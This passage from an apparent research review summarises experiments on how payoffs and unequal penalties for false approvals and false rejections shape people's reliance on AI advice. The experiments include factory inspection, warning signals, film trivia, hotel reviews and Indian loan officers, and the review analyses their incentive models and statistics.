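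### A classifier set for different incentives

The company that supplies an AI may weigh the two errors differently from the reviewer who uses it. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, studied this mismatch with 30 students who played quality inspectors in a factory. Each item appeared as a rectangle. Defective items tended to be longer than intact ones, but the lengths overlapped. A classification system marked each item with a small square next to the rectangle, red for defective and green for intact. The students then accepted or rejected the item and learned whether they had been right.

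A correct decision earned 1 point, rejecting an intact item lost 1, and accepting a defective one lost 2. Compared with a correct decision, a false rejection therefore left an inspector 2 points worse off and a false approval 3 points worse off, a ratio of 1.5. This put the threshold for rejecting an item at a 40% probability that it was defective. Since 40% of the items were defective, an inspector working alone would have done best with a neutral criterion.

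Every student worked with two systems, for 100 trials each. Both had a sensitivity of 2.3, far better than the students' own, which the researchers had set at 1. One system used the criterion that was best for the students' payoffs. The other used a much lower one, suited to somebody who considers a false approval about 50 times as costly as a false rejection. Out of 1,000 items, the systems would sort them like this:

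| | Matching criterion | Shifted criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Red, defective | 350 | 398 |
| Red, intact (false alarm) | 75 | 388 |
| Green, defective (miss) | 50 | 2 |
| Green, intact | 525 | 212 |

With the shifted system, a green square is almost always right, but a red one is right only about half the time. A good inspector would accept every green item and judge the red ones largely for herself.

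Douer and Meyer measured responsibility as the share of the uncertainty about a person's decisions that remains once one knows the colour of the square. The score runs from 0% for someone who always follows the system to 100% for someone who ignores it. The best possible use of the systems would have scored 12% with the matching criterion and 73% with the shifted one, but the students scored 43% and 85%.

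The students' sense of responsibility also rose, from 2.3 to 4.2 on a seven-point scale. The measure came from questions about how much they had used the system and whether they could have done as well without it, so it reflects how much they thought they had contributed, not how much blame they expected. They also rated the shifted system as much worse at telling good items from bad (3.6 compared with 5.9), although the two systems were equally sensitive. The lower rating is understandable, because the shifted system mislabeled 39% of the items and the other only about 13%.

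Whether the students were right to use their own judgement depends on the system. The figures below are the expected error costs per 1,000 items, calculated from the standard detection model with the students' payoffs and average cutoffs:

| | Matching criterion | Shifted criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Judging without the system | 740 | 740 |
| Following every red and green square | 300 | 780 |
| Using the students' average cutoffs | 350 | 660 |
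| Best combination of person and system | 290 | 580 |

Inspectors who behaved like the average student would have scored higher by following the matching system blindly. With the shifted system, overriding saved them about 120 points. Following that system blindly would have been worse than having no system, although it was far more sensitive than they were. A bank that buys an AI set for someone else's cost ratio could have the same problem, in which case its reviewers' overrides would be useful.

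The students responded well to red squares from the shifted system but trusted its green squares too little. After a green square, their cutoff (the point on the length scale above which an inspector rejects an item) should have been 4.6, but it averaged 0.6. An inspector with a cutoff of 0.6 rejects about 14% of the intact items that the system has cleared and catches hardly any defects by doing so.

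Inexperience explains some of this. Nobody told the students how accurate the systems were, and they saw only about 20 green squares from the shifted one. Twenty correct greens would be compatible with an error rate as high as 14%. But even at that rate the best cutoff is about 1.4, so the students were more cautious than their limited experience justified.

An earlier experiment in the same paper, with 60 students, suggests that people overrate their own judgement when it is poor. Students with a sensitivity of 2.3 who used a system with a sensitivity of 1 had a responsibility score of 85%, close to the ideal 87%. When the students had a sensitivity of 1 and the system 2.3, they scored 46%, although the ideal was 12%. In that condition, the students and the system together had a sensitivity of 2.0, lower than the system would have had alone.

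Participants had little financial incentive to perform well, because they received a fixed payment of about $12 and their points only affected their chances in a draw for about $29. The payoffs also stayed the same throughout, so the experiment shows how people react to a machine set for different error penalties, but not how they react when their own penalties change.

### Paying for protection

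In *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026) used larger sums and told participants exactly how reliable each warning was. The 207 participants started with $25 and lost $20 if a randomly drawn ball was black, unless they had paid $5 for protection. Going without protection corresponds to approving a case, and buying it corresponds to rejecting one. A false approval therefore costs $15 more than protection would have, and a false rejection wastes $5. The cost ratio is again 3, and a person who cares only about expected earnings should buy protection when the chance of a black ball is above 25%.

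When participants had no warning to guide them, 13% bought protection against a 10% chance of loss, and 70% bought it against a 30% chance. About 29% of participants started buying at a chance of 15% or lower, which Ugarov and colleagues interpret as risk aversion.

The warnings came from groups of cartoon gremlins. Some gremlins were honest, some always answered "black", and some always answered "white". Participants could see how many of each kind were in the group, but not which one had given the hint. After a "white" hint they behaved as follows:

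| Gremlins in the group | Average chance of a black ball | Share who bought protection | Share who should have bought it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Honest, plus some who always answer "black" | 0% | 28% | 0% |
| Honest, plus some who always answer "white" | 12% | 24% | 6% |
| All three kinds | 11% | 41% | 8% |

The last column assumes that people care only about expected money, but this assumption doesn't affect the second row. A gremlin who always answers "black" cannot have given a "white" hint, so the hint came from an honest gremlin and the ball is certainly white. Yet 28% of participants paid $5 to insure against something that could not happen, which no degree of risk aversion explains.

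Ugarov and colleagues also asked participants to estimate probabilities, which detection experiments often don't do. In this situation the estimates averaged 21% when they should have been zero, so the excess caution came at least partly from overestimating the risk rather than from a low threshold for buying protection. Some of it was probably confusion, since about 17% of participants failed to buy protection when an all-honest group had told them the ball was black. But only 5% bought needless protection when every gremlin was honest, so the possibility of false alarms made people doubt the all-clear. Similarly, Wiczorek and Meyer's participants re-checked after silence from an alarm prone to false alarms, and Douer and Meyer's students rejected items that a similar system had cleared. Ugarov and colleagues' participants doubted the all-clear even though they had all the information they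 needed to see that it was reliable.

The participants also said how much they would pay for each warning. For someone who cares only about expected money, its value depends on how common black balls are as well as on the payoffs:

| Chance of a black ball | Perfect warning | 20% false alarms | 20% misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.50 | $0.60 | $1.20 |
| 50% | $2.50 | $2.00 | $1.00 |

When bad events are rare, false alarms reduce a warning's value more than misses do, even though each miss costs three times as much, because there are many more occasions for a false alarm. Misses matter more when bad events are common. Participants didn't adjust enough for this. With a 10% or 20% chance of a black ball, they overpaid by an average of 61 cents for warnings that gave false alarms but never missed a black ball. With a 30% or 50% chance, they underpaid for the same kind of warning by 44 cents,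 although this difference is less statistically certain. Ugarov and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that people treat false alarms and misses alike.

If loan reviewers do the same, a bank can't expect them to work out for themselves what an AI's error rates mean for their costs. The bank would help them more by saying that 1 in 100 "approve" recommendations ends in default than by saying that the AI has a high false alarm rate.

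### Unequal penalties and machines prone to one error

A bank reviewer may override many of an AI's "reject" recommendations because the AI raises too many false alarms, which changes her estimate of the risk, or because the bank penalizes false rejections heavily, which changes her threshold for rejecting.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) varied the type of error the AI made but attached no penalty to either type. Participants classified images of tissue from fictitious patients as positive or negative for an invented disease, depending on whether most cells were dark or light. A simulated AI gave wrong advice on 10 of the 60 images, always those with one particular mix of cells. For some participants it mislabeled healthy tissue as diseased, which corresponds to a false rejection, and for others it mislabeled diseased tissue as healthy, which corresponds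 to a false approval.

The researchers expected people to resist false negatives more than false positives, because missing a disease seems worse than a needless follow-up. In their first experiment, with 175 students, people did accept more wrong advice when the AI's error was a false positive. But the researchers had not planned this comparison, so they ran two more experiments to check it, with 198 and 243 participants recruited online. The type of error had no significant effect in either.

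This is weak evidence that the type of error doesn't matter. In the second experiment, participants who had not been warned about AI errors misclassified 35% of the critical images when the AI's mistake was a false positive and 24% when it was a false negative. In the third experiment, the overall difference just missed significance (p = 0.06). The difference was in the expected direction each time, and the samples could easily have been too small to detect a modest effect.

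The result is even weaker evidence about penalties. Online participants received a fixed payment of about £1.30 whatever they answered, so they could only imagine a difference between the consequences of the two errors. Vicente and Matute acknowledge that participants may have treated the errors as equally serious, and suggest that future work attach different consequences to each error.

An experimenter could separate the two influences by building two AIs of equal sensitivity, one prone to false alarms and one to misses, and having people use each under two payoff schemes. Differences between people who used the same AI under different schemes would show the effect of the penalty. Wiczorek and Meyer's study comes closest to this design, but it varied how risky the situation seemed rather than the relative penalties for the two errors.

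### From rectangles to loan files

Simple cases let researchers calculate the best criterion, but they leave out much of what a reviewer does. A loan reviewer who fears a default can check the applicant's employer, compare bank statements or call a colleague, and may become better at telling good loans from bad. Experiments with a single cue can't show whether a penalty leads to this improvement, because an inspector learns little more about a rectangle by looking at it longer.

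The participants were mostly students and online volunteers, who had no reputation or job to protect. Bad cases were also common, at 40% of the factory's items and half of the people in the memory test that paid money. An experienced loan officer may see one default in twenty loans and have years of practice allowing for that. She may respond to the cost ratio more accurately than a student, or habit may make her slower to adjust when it changes.

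The machines were also simple, signalling with a coloured square and no explanation. A current AI system can write a paragraph on why an applicant is a poor risk, which may change the reviewer's estimate of that risk as well as her willingness to override the system.

Feedback could matter most for the distrust of all-clears. The students in the factory task learned the truth about every item, including those they rejected, so they saw all of the shifted system's many false alarms. A loan reviewer doesn't learn whether the applicants she rejects would have repaid. She may therefore notice fewer of an AI's false alarms and trust its "approve" recommendations more than the students trusted a green square.

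## Online experiments that penalise wrong answers given with AI advice

Recent online experiments on AI advice mostly vary the penalty for errors in general, rather than penalising one type of error more than another. Even this is fairly new. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *When Thinking Pays Off* that they knew of only one earlier study of AI advice that had varied the reward for a correct decision.

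Holstein and colleagues had people classify distorted photographs. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked about films, and Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. They paid as follows:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Cost of any error |
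|---|---|---|---|
| Films, with stakes | +10 cents | −10 cents | 20 cents |
| Hotel reviews, ordinary pay | +50 cents | 0 | 50 cents |
| Hotel reviews, with a penalty | +50 cents | −80 cents | 130 cents |
| Photographs, ordinary pay | +6 pence | 0 | 6 pence |

These experiments penalise all errors equally, which leaves the approval threshold at 50%, so they can't show whether people become more reluctant to approve than to reject. But they show whether people facing heavier penalties decline to answer, work harder or use the AI differently. A reviewer might respond in any of these ways to a heavier penalty for false approvals.

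### Declining to answer

Marcoccia and colleagues ran five experiments with 3,132 participants. Everyone got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could leave an answer blank or write "I don't know", much as a reviewer who is unsure about a loan can often pass it to a colleague. Some participants could also consult an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, which the researchers chose because it nearly always got these questions wrong. The later experiments used a fixed set of 18 stored answers from the model. The paper's answer key counts two of the 18 as acceptable, so someone who copied the AI every time would score about 11%.

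The first two experiments, with 314 and 310 people respectively, had no stakes. Participants without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions in the first experiment and 44% in the second, while those who could consult it declined 6% and 3%.

The other three experiments also varied the stakes. When there were stakes, a right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong answer cost 10 cents and "I don't know" paid nothing, so a participant maximising expected earnings should have answered whenever she thought she was more likely right than wrong. In Studies 2 and 3 participants chose whether to ask the AI, and in Study 4 its answer appeared automatically.

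| | No AI, no stakes | No AI, stakes | AI, no stakes | AI, stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer, Study 2 (812 people) | 17% | 21% | 1% | 2% |
| Declined to answer, Study 3 (843 people) | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Declined to answer, Study 4 (853 people) | 35% | 39% | 1% | 7% |
| Correct, Study 2 | 28% | 33% | 10% | 17% |
| Correct, Study 3 | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
| Correct, Study 4 | 27% | 27% | 7% | 14% |

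The AI had a far larger effect on how often people abstained than the financial stakes did. In Study 2, the stakes did not significantly change how often people abstained. In Study 3, where every question came with a reminder of the payment rule, the stakes significantly increased abstaining both with and without the AI. In Study 4, the increase was significant only among people who saw AI answers.

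Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that the AI would weaken the effect of stakes on abstaining. They found no sign of this in any of the three experiments and concluded that AI and stakes work largely independently. That conclusion depends on whether the change in abstention is measured in absolute or relative terms. In Study 3, the stakes raised abstention by a similar number of percentage points without the AI (9) and with it (6). But relative to its starting level, abstention rose by less than a third without the AI and more than quadrupled with it.

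When people had access to the AI, stakes also raised the share of correct answers by 5 to 7 percentage points in each experiment, probably in part because people asked for advice less often. Over six questions, the average number of requests fell from 5.4 to 4.9 in Study 2 and from 5.3 to 4.5 in Study 3. Asking less was bound to help because the advice was nearly always wrong, but it would have lowered scores if the AI had been good. The improvement therefore isn't evidence that stakes help people tell good advice from bad. Some participants may also have looked up answers elsewhere, which the researchers did not record.

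Even with money at stake, participants answered far too often. Judging by the Study 3 averages, those with the AI lost about 36 cents over the six questions, nearly as much as their base payment of £0.30, while those without it lost about 3 cents. Participants would have lost nothing if they had written "I don't know" for all six questions.

The confidence ratings from Study 2 suggest that the AI raised people's estimates of being right and may not have changed how confident they needed to be to answer. This differs from one interpretation that Marcoccia and colleagues offer, that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond. With stakes, average confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 was 38 without the AI and 74 with it. Someone who believes she has a 74% chance of being right should answer, because the break-even point is 50%. If either group ignored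 the payoffs, it was the people without the AI, who answered 79% of the questions with an average confidence well below 50. This evidence is only suggestive, because a confidence rating is not quite a probability and an average can hide a mixture of sure and unsure answers.

Trusting the AI was not foolish either. Nobody told participants that it was unreliable on details like these, and when the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, they were often right on all but the hardest question. People who had found chatbots dependable on other subjects had little reason to expect this one to fail almost every time.

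### Whether checking is worth the effort

Checking AI advice takes effort, while accepting it takes none. Holstein and colleagues argue that ordinary pay therefore encourages over-reliance, even among people who know exactly how good the AI is. They start from a 2021 payoff framework by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, in which a person either accepts the AI's answer or solves the task herself.

Let γ be the reward for a right answer, β the penalty for a wrong one, and λ the cost of the effort of solving the task. The AI is right with probability P_AI, and the person with probability P_H if she works it out herself. Her expected payoffs are:

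- accepting: P_AI × γ − (1 − P_AI) × β
- solving: P_H × γ − (1 − P_H) × β − λ

Accepting is at least as good when

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β).

The last term is how much less accurate than the reviewer the AI can be before checking its answers is worth her effort. Suppose a right answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one earns nothing, and avoiding the effort of checking is worth 1.5 pence to her. The term is then 1.5/6, or 25 percentage points. If she would be right 80% of the time by herself, she should accept the answers of any AI that is right at least 55% of the time. A penalty of 6 pence for wrong answers halves the term to 12.5 points, so she should accept only if the AI is right at least 67.5% of the time.

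Holstein and colleagues call this a misalignment of incentives, but checking takes effort, and a bank may also prefer its reviewers not to spend twenty minutes on a file to avoid a small risk. Incentives are misaligned when the bank has more to lose from an error than the reviewer does. If a mistake costs the bank £1,000 but only slightly lowers the reviewer's bonus, she will check far less than the bank would like.

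The model implies that a larger penalty for any error should make people check more. Haduong and Smith ran a relevant experiment with 302 workers from the recruitment platform Prolific. Each worker read 24 hotel reviews. For each review, they first judged whether it was genuine or deceptive, then saw an AI's verdict and gave a final answer. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was right on half of them. Every participant judged eight reviews for ordinary pay, eight with the 80-cent penalty, and eight with a 30-second limit for earning the bonus. About a third of participants saw only the verdict, a third also saw the words that counted towards it, and a third saw a written explanation from ChatGPT.

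When mistakes cost them money, participants spent 40% more time on their first answer and 10% more on the advice, but their accuracy barely changed. Haduong and Smith also measured how often people who started out wrong switched after correct advice, and how often people who started out right resisted incorrect advice. Without an explanation, the penalty reduced resistance to bad advice by 6%. With ChatGPT's explanation, it reduced switching to good advice by 5% and resistance to bad advice by 8%. With highlighted words, people accepted good advice more often under the penalty and resisted bad advice about as often as without it. In the regressions, the pay condition did not significantly predict either measure, so these differences could easily be noise.

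Haduong and Smith predicted that the penalty would improve people's use of advice, but they rejected that hypothesis. They first circulated the paper as *Raising the Stakes*, claiming in the subtitle that performance pressure improves AI-assisted decision making, but changed "improves" to "influences" in the new title. The change matters for anyone who cites the earlier version as evidence that higher stakes make people more discerning.

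The task may explain why the extra time didn't help. People judge these reviews correctly about 55% of the time, which is close to chance, so reading more closely may reveal little. Holstein and colleagues cite 2015 work by Ho and others showing that performance pay improves crowdworkers' output only on tasks where effort makes a difference. A loan file usually contains more to check than a hotel review, so extra time may help more there.

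The penalty was also harsh for such a hard task. Breaking even required 62% accuracy, and participants couldn't skip a review. However, the researchers guaranteed everyone at least $20 an hour. The limited-liability problem therefore applies here too, because a worker who knew about the guarantee and expected to fall below it had little to lose from another mistake.

The experiment is sometimes useful as evidence on loss framing, which means describing the same payment as a possible loss instead of a possible gain. But the penalty condition also raised the cost of an error from 50 cents to $1.30. To isolate the effect of framing, an experimenter would have to compare the penalty condition with one that pays $1.30 for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one.

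Two tests of risk aversion did not predict how participants used the advice, and their results conflicted. A personality questionnaire classed 65% of participants as risk-loving, while a series of choices between gambles classed 70% as risk-averse. Risk aversion should not have mattered, because both answers put the same amount of money at stake.

### Following a good AI and a bad one

Stakes made people use the AI less in the film experiments, but more in *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues, 2026, *Management Science*). Almost 1,500 people estimated the nightly prices of ten Airbnb apartments in Vienna. About two thirds saw an algorithm's estimate after making their own and could then revise. Some got a fixed payment, some earned more for better estimates, and some competed in a tournament.

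Greiner and colleagues report that performance pay and a tournament both made people rely more on the algorithm than fixed pay did. They measured reliance by the weight of advice, which is 0 if a person keeps her first estimate and 1 if she adopts the algorithm's. Among people who received ordinary AI advice, performance pay raised this weight by 0.14 on the first apartment and by about 0.09 on later ones. The tournament raised it by 0.05 to 0.07, but the increase on the first apartment was not statistically significant.

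Participants were right to move towards the algorithm's estimate, because a formula that predicts the true price from both estimates puts about 94% of the weight on the algorithm's and 6% on the participant's. Yet performance pay did not clearly reduce the errors in people's final estimates, probably because people differed so much in their first guesses and in how far they moved that a shift of this size was hard to detect in the errors.

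Performance pay also made people slower at first. With ordinary AI advice, it added about 24 seconds to the time they spent on the first apartment, but only about 4 seconds on each of the last five, and that smaller difference could be chance. A penalty that a reviewer has worked under for years may therefore affect her effort less than a new one does in a half-hour experiment.

Greiner and colleagues contrast their result with experiments by Arkes and others in 1986 and by Ashton in 1990, in which financial incentives undermined the benefits of an algorithm. Participants seemed to respond by putting in unproductive effort of their own when they would have done better to rely on the algorithm. So people with more to lose may trust a good algorithm more, or may feel that they ought to do the work themselves.

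The film and apartment experiments are weak evidence that higher stakes lead people towards good advice and away from bad. Their results fit that pattern, but the experiments differ in many other ways. For example, people guessing a price can move part of the way towards the advice, while people answering a film question usually have to accept or reject it. When Haduong and Smith mixed good and bad advice within one task, the penalty did not help people tell the two apart. A convincing test would give people the same task with either a good or a bad AI and vary the stakes for both.

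### Paying people to answer without the AI

Holstein and colleagues propose a bonus θ for people who solve a task themselves and get it right. With the bonus, accepting the AI's answer is the better choice when

P_AI ≥ P_H + (θ × P_H − λ) / (γ + β).

A bonus of λ / P_H exactly cancels the effect of effort, so the person accepts only if the AI is at least as accurate as she is. In the earlier example, where her effort is worth 1.5 pence and her accuracy is 80%, that bonus is about 1.9 pence. A larger bonus makes her refuse advice from an AI that is more accurate than she is.

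Holstein and colleagues assigned 180 people to three pay schemes, 60 to each. Participants had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each photograph, they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then chose whether to accept that answer or classify the photograph themselves. The researchers selected photographs so that the AI and people would each be right about half the time, though often on different ones. People were better than the AI on ten of the 30.

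The static bonus applied to every photograph, while the dynamic bonus applied only when the AI's confidence was below 50%. The researchers halved the basic reward in both schemes to keep the maximum payout the same. Nobody lost money for a wrong answer, so the payments did not include the theory's penalty β.

| | Ordinary pay | Static bonus | Dynamic bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, accepted from the AI | 6p | 3p | 3p |
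| Right answer, solved alone | 6p | 6p | 9p if AI confidence was low, otherwise 3p |
| Accepted the AI's answer | 51% | 13% | 20% |
| "Solved" but gave the AI's answer | 17% | 45% | 32% |
| Photographs finished | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| Accuracy overall | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people beat the AI | 50% | 48% | 57% |

Both bonuses made people accept the AI's answers much less often. The averages probably exaggerate the drop, because the researchers' weighting gives the most influence to people who always or never accepted. Averaging the published rates for the three types of photograph still shows a large fall, from 48% without a bonus to 21% and 33% with the two bonuses.

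With the static bonus, many people chose to "solve" a photograph and then entered the answer the AI had just shown them, which Holstein and colleagues call gaming. Some of the increase in answers matching the AI's would have happened without gaming, since a person who honestly solves more photographs will also agree with the AI more often. But several participants openly described gaming the bonus. One wrote that, even with a correct recommendation, "I would tend to solve the task myself in order to receive the bonus".

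The static bonus was also too large for the effort involved. The researchers set it so that people would earn the same by accepting every answer as by solving every photograph, assuming that each photograph takes 20 seconds to solve and so a person can finish only 15 in five minutes. But people in this group finished 27 on average and solved more than 20 of them alone. Solving took them little time and doubled the payment for a right answer. An employer who rewards "independent" decisions could easily make the same mistake, because she sees the reviewer's decision but not how much thought went into it.

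The accuracy results are less certain than the paper's significance tests suggest. Holstein and colleagues report a standardised difference of 0.10 between the static bonus and ordinary pay, with a t statistic of 6.0. With two groups of 60 people, a difference that small would normally give a t of about 0.5, which is far from significant. The 7-point gain from the dynamic bonus on photographs where people beat the AI has a standardised difference of 0.25, which would normally give a t of about 1.4. This gain may be real, but a sample of this size can't establish it. The changes in how often people accepted the AI's answers are large enough to be significant even with groups of this size.

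A bonus for answering without the AI in effect penalises following it, which is the reverse of an override penalty. Suppose a loan reviewer receives a penalty of 1 for either type of error, plus 2 more if she made the error by following the AI. She then approves applicants with a default risk below 25% if the AI recommended approval, and below 75% if it recommended rejection. She would therefore reject an applicant with a 30% risk of default if the AI recommended approval, and approve the same applicant if it recommended rejection.

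A reviewer can face this kind of penalty through her reputation, even if her contract doesn't mention it. If she expects her manager to think less of people who rely on the AI, she has a reason to follow it less whenever the manager can see its recommendation next to her decision. This is true even if she trusts the AI and both types of error carry the same penalty. Another manager might instead blame her for overriding the AI. Showing the advice to an evaluator can therefore lead a reviewer to follow it more or less, depending on what she thinks the evaluator wants to see.

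### From equal to unequal penalties

The clearest lesson for unequal penalties concerns effort. Suppose each of the AI's recommendations has a 10% chance of being wrong, and a full check reveals the truth but costs the reviewer the equivalent of 0.3. The expected saving from a check is 10% of the cost of the error it would prevent:

| Cost of errors | Saving from checking "approve" | Saving from checking "reject" | What she should check |
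|---|---|---|---|
| Both cost 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Neither |
| Both cost 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Both |
| False approval costs 4, false rejection 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | Only "approve" |

If wrongful approvals are penalised more than wrongful rejections, a reviewer should check the applicants the AI recommends approving and accept its recommended rejections without checking. She would look diligent on the first group and over-reliant on the second, and an average over both would hide this difference.

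The dynamic bonus offers some indirect support for this prediction. Participants accepted the AI's answer on 10% of the photographs that carried a bonus and 45% of those that didn't, so they may well have put more effort into the photographs that paid more. But the bonus appeared only when the AI's confidence was low, which also gave participants a reason to accept fewer answers. Participants also saw the bonus on the screen for each photograph, whereas a loan reviewer has to remember that a default would cost her more.

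Experiments that penalise both types of error equally provide much less evidence about thresholds, because raising both penalties together gives a reviewer no reason to change her threshold. If larger equal penalties have no effect on her decisions, that doesn't show that she doesn't respond to penalties.

The results on abstaining are also hard to transfer. Suppose a reviewer can refer a case to a colleague at a cost of 0.4 to herself. Her best choice depends on the risk of default as follows:

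| Cost of errors | Approve | Refer | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cost 1 | Below 40% | 40% to 60% | Above 60% |
| Both cost 2 | Below 20% | 20% to 80% | Above 80% |
| False approval costs 4, false rejection 1 | Below 10% | 10% to 60% | Above 60% |

Doubling the penalties for both false approvals and false rejections makes a reviewer refer more of the cases she would have approved and more of those she would have rejected. Raising only the penalty for false approvals makes her refer more of the cases she would have approved, but doesn't change how many of the others she refers. The experiments can't show whether people would make this distinction, because a question about films has no equivalent of approving or rejecting. They do suggest that AI advice could reduce referrals under either scheme, if it makes reviewers as confident as it made the film participants.

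When an employer raises the penalty for false approvals from 1 to 4, the overall stakes rise along with the ratio between the two penalties. A reviewer might then spend longer on each file, which could change her decisions even if her threshold for approval stays the same. To separate the two effects, an experimenter could compare a penalty of 1 for each error with penalties of 1.6 for false approvals and 0.4 for false rejections, which have the same total but a ratio of 4. Haduong and Smith's hotel-review data could provide a useful baseline, because genuine and deceptive reviews were equally common and the AI was right on half of each, but they report only combined results for the two types. Separate counts would show whether an equal penalty for both errors changes how willing people are to call a review genuine.

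## Experiments on approval decisions in lending, medicine and bail

In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper paid professional loan officers under contracts that varied the relative cost of false approvals and false rejections. The officers had no AI advice, so the experiment gives a baseline for how experienced reviewers respond to unequal penalties.

The 206 officers worked for commercial banks in India and had a median of ten years' experience. In each session they judged six applications for small-business loans of about $3,000 to $10,000. A large lender had already processed the applications, so the researchers knew how the loans had turned out. Each set contained four loans that had performed well, one that had gone bad and one application that the lender had turned down. The researchers chose this mix to match what officers reported seeing at work, and did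 not tell the participants about it.

The contracts paid these amounts per file, in rupees. The median officer earned about 125 rupees an hour in her normal job.

| Contract | Approves a good loan | Approves a bad loan | Rejects | Cost ratio | Approval threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 50% |
| High-powered | 50 | −100 | 0 | 2 | 33% |
| Origination bonus | 20 | 20 | 0 | None | 100% |

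The last two columns follow from the payments. Under the baseline contract, either error costs an officer 10 rupees. Under the high-powered contract, a false approval costs 100 and a false rejection costs 50. The origination bonus always pays 20 rupees more for approving than for rejecting, so an officer who cared only about money would approve every file without reading it.

The high-powered contract also raised the combined cost of the two errors from 20 rupees under the baseline to 150. An officer who approved all six files would earn 80 of a possible 100 rupees under the baseline contract but nothing under the high-powered one, because she would lose the 200 rupees earned on four good loans to two bad ones. This counts the application that the lender had turned down as a bad loan, as in the paper's calculation of the worst possible session. The high-powered contract therefore gave her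 much more reason to read carefully, as well as more reason to reject. To isolate the effect of changing the ratio between the error costs, the researchers would have needed a comparison contract with the same total stakes and equal error costs, such as 75 for a good loan, −75 for a bad one and nothing for a rejection.

### What the loan officers did

These are the averages for sessions with immediate pay:

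| | Baseline | High-powered | Origination bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, all files | 72% | 69% | 84% |
| Approved, loans that performed | 78% | 75% | 87% |
| Approved, loans that went bad | 72% | 61% | 81% |
| Approved, applications the lender had turned down | 49% | 52% | 71% |
| Correct decisions | 64% | 64% | 65% |
| Lender's profit per approved loan | $693 | $801 | $648 |

Officers on the origination bonus approved 81% of the loans that went bad, compared with 61% for those on the high-powered contract. The share of correct decisions was almost the same under all three contracts, so measuring only accuracy would have missed the effect of pay.

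The origination bonus had the clearest effect on approvals. In Cole and colleagues' regressions, it raised the approval rate by about 8 percentage points, whether or not they compared the same officers and files. But officers still turned down 16% of applications, even though each rejection cost them 20 rupees, or about ten minutes' wages. Cole and colleagues think officers cared about their reputations and careers even in an experiment. A bank that pays by volume may therefore see less reckless lending than one would expect from the payments alone.

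The high-powered contract reduced approvals by between 0.4 and 3.6 percentage points, depending on the regression, and only the 3.6-point drop is even marginally significant. Officers' approval rate fell by 11 points for loans that went bad but hardly changed for good loans. This looks more like better judgement than a lower threshold for rejection, which should also have led officers to reject more good loans. However, the 11-point drop shrinks to 6 points and loses significance when the regression compares the same officers and files.

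The officers had trouble telling good loans from bad under both contracts. Under the baseline contract, they rejected 28% of the loans that went bad and 22% of those that performed, a sensitivity of only about 0.2. Under the high-powered contract, their sensitivity was about 0.4. Kantner and colleagues' students had similarly low sensitivity and also shifted their criterion much less than their payoffs warranted. Ten years of lending experience doesn't seem to remove this tendency, although averaging over many officers and files can make individual officers look less discerning than they are.

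The high-powered contract raised the lender's profit per approved loan by about $150 to $175, or roughly 2.5% of a typical loan. Profit per file screened rose by $85 to $115, but this estimate was less certain. The origination bonus significantly reduced profit per approved loan, by about $166, only in sessions where officers had to pay for information. Loans in this market carried interest rates of 15 to 30%, so even lax lending made money on average. With thinner margins, the same extra approvals could have produced a loss.

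Cole and colleagues also measured effort by counting how many sections of a file each officer opened. The high-powered contract increased this by about 0.4 sections, from an average of about five. In some sessions, officers received 108 rupees that they could keep or spend on information, at 3 rupees a section. According to the paper's text, the high-powered contract led these officers to open 0.8 to 1.2 more sections. But a later table gives the same figures as rupees spent, and puts the increase at 0.25 to 0.35 sections. The smaller increase is more plausible because it roughly matches the rupees spent. Even that increase suggests that officers were willing to give up money to avoid mistakes.

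Pay may also have changed how risky the applications looked to the officers. They scored each application's credit quality from 0 to 100, and these scores did not affect their pay. Scores were about 0.15 standard deviations higher under the origination bonus than under the baseline. The officers may have read less carefully and missed warning signs, or they may have wanted to avoid approving loans they had just scored badly. Cole and colleagues conclude that incentives distort risk assessment, but the difference falls to almost zero (0.006 standard deviations) when they compare the same officers and the same loans. The evidence for this distortion is much weaker than the evidence that volume pay increases approvals.

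The amount officers read varied more between officers than between contracts. An officer at the 75th percentile of effort opened about 45% more sections than one at the 25th. Older officers put in less effort, which fits the idea that people with fewer working years left worry less about promotion. Risk-averse officers were more likely to approve loans that went bad, although the simple theory predicts that they would approve fewer loans. But the researchers classed anyone who never plays the lottery as risk-averse. That included three quarters of those who answered, and avoiding the lottery may be a poor guide to how a person lends a bank's money.

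### Delayed pay and limited losses

A bank usually learns about a default months after approving the loan, so it has to delay any pay that depends on defaults. To test the effect of this delay, Cole and colleagues paid some officers at the end of the session and others 90 days later. If the delay reduces the value of every payment to an officer by the same proportion, the cost ratio stays at 2 and her threshold at 33%, but she has less reason to spend money on information now to earn a bonus later.

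The results for effort fit this prediction. Officers spent 1.2 rupees more per file on information than under the baseline when high-powered pay was immediate, and about 0.5 rupees less when it was delayed. The gap between the two was highly significant, so the delay clearly weakened the incentive to investigate. Its effect on the threshold remains uncertain, because approvals fell by 4.8 points with immediate pay and 2.1 with delayed pay, a difference that could be due to chance.

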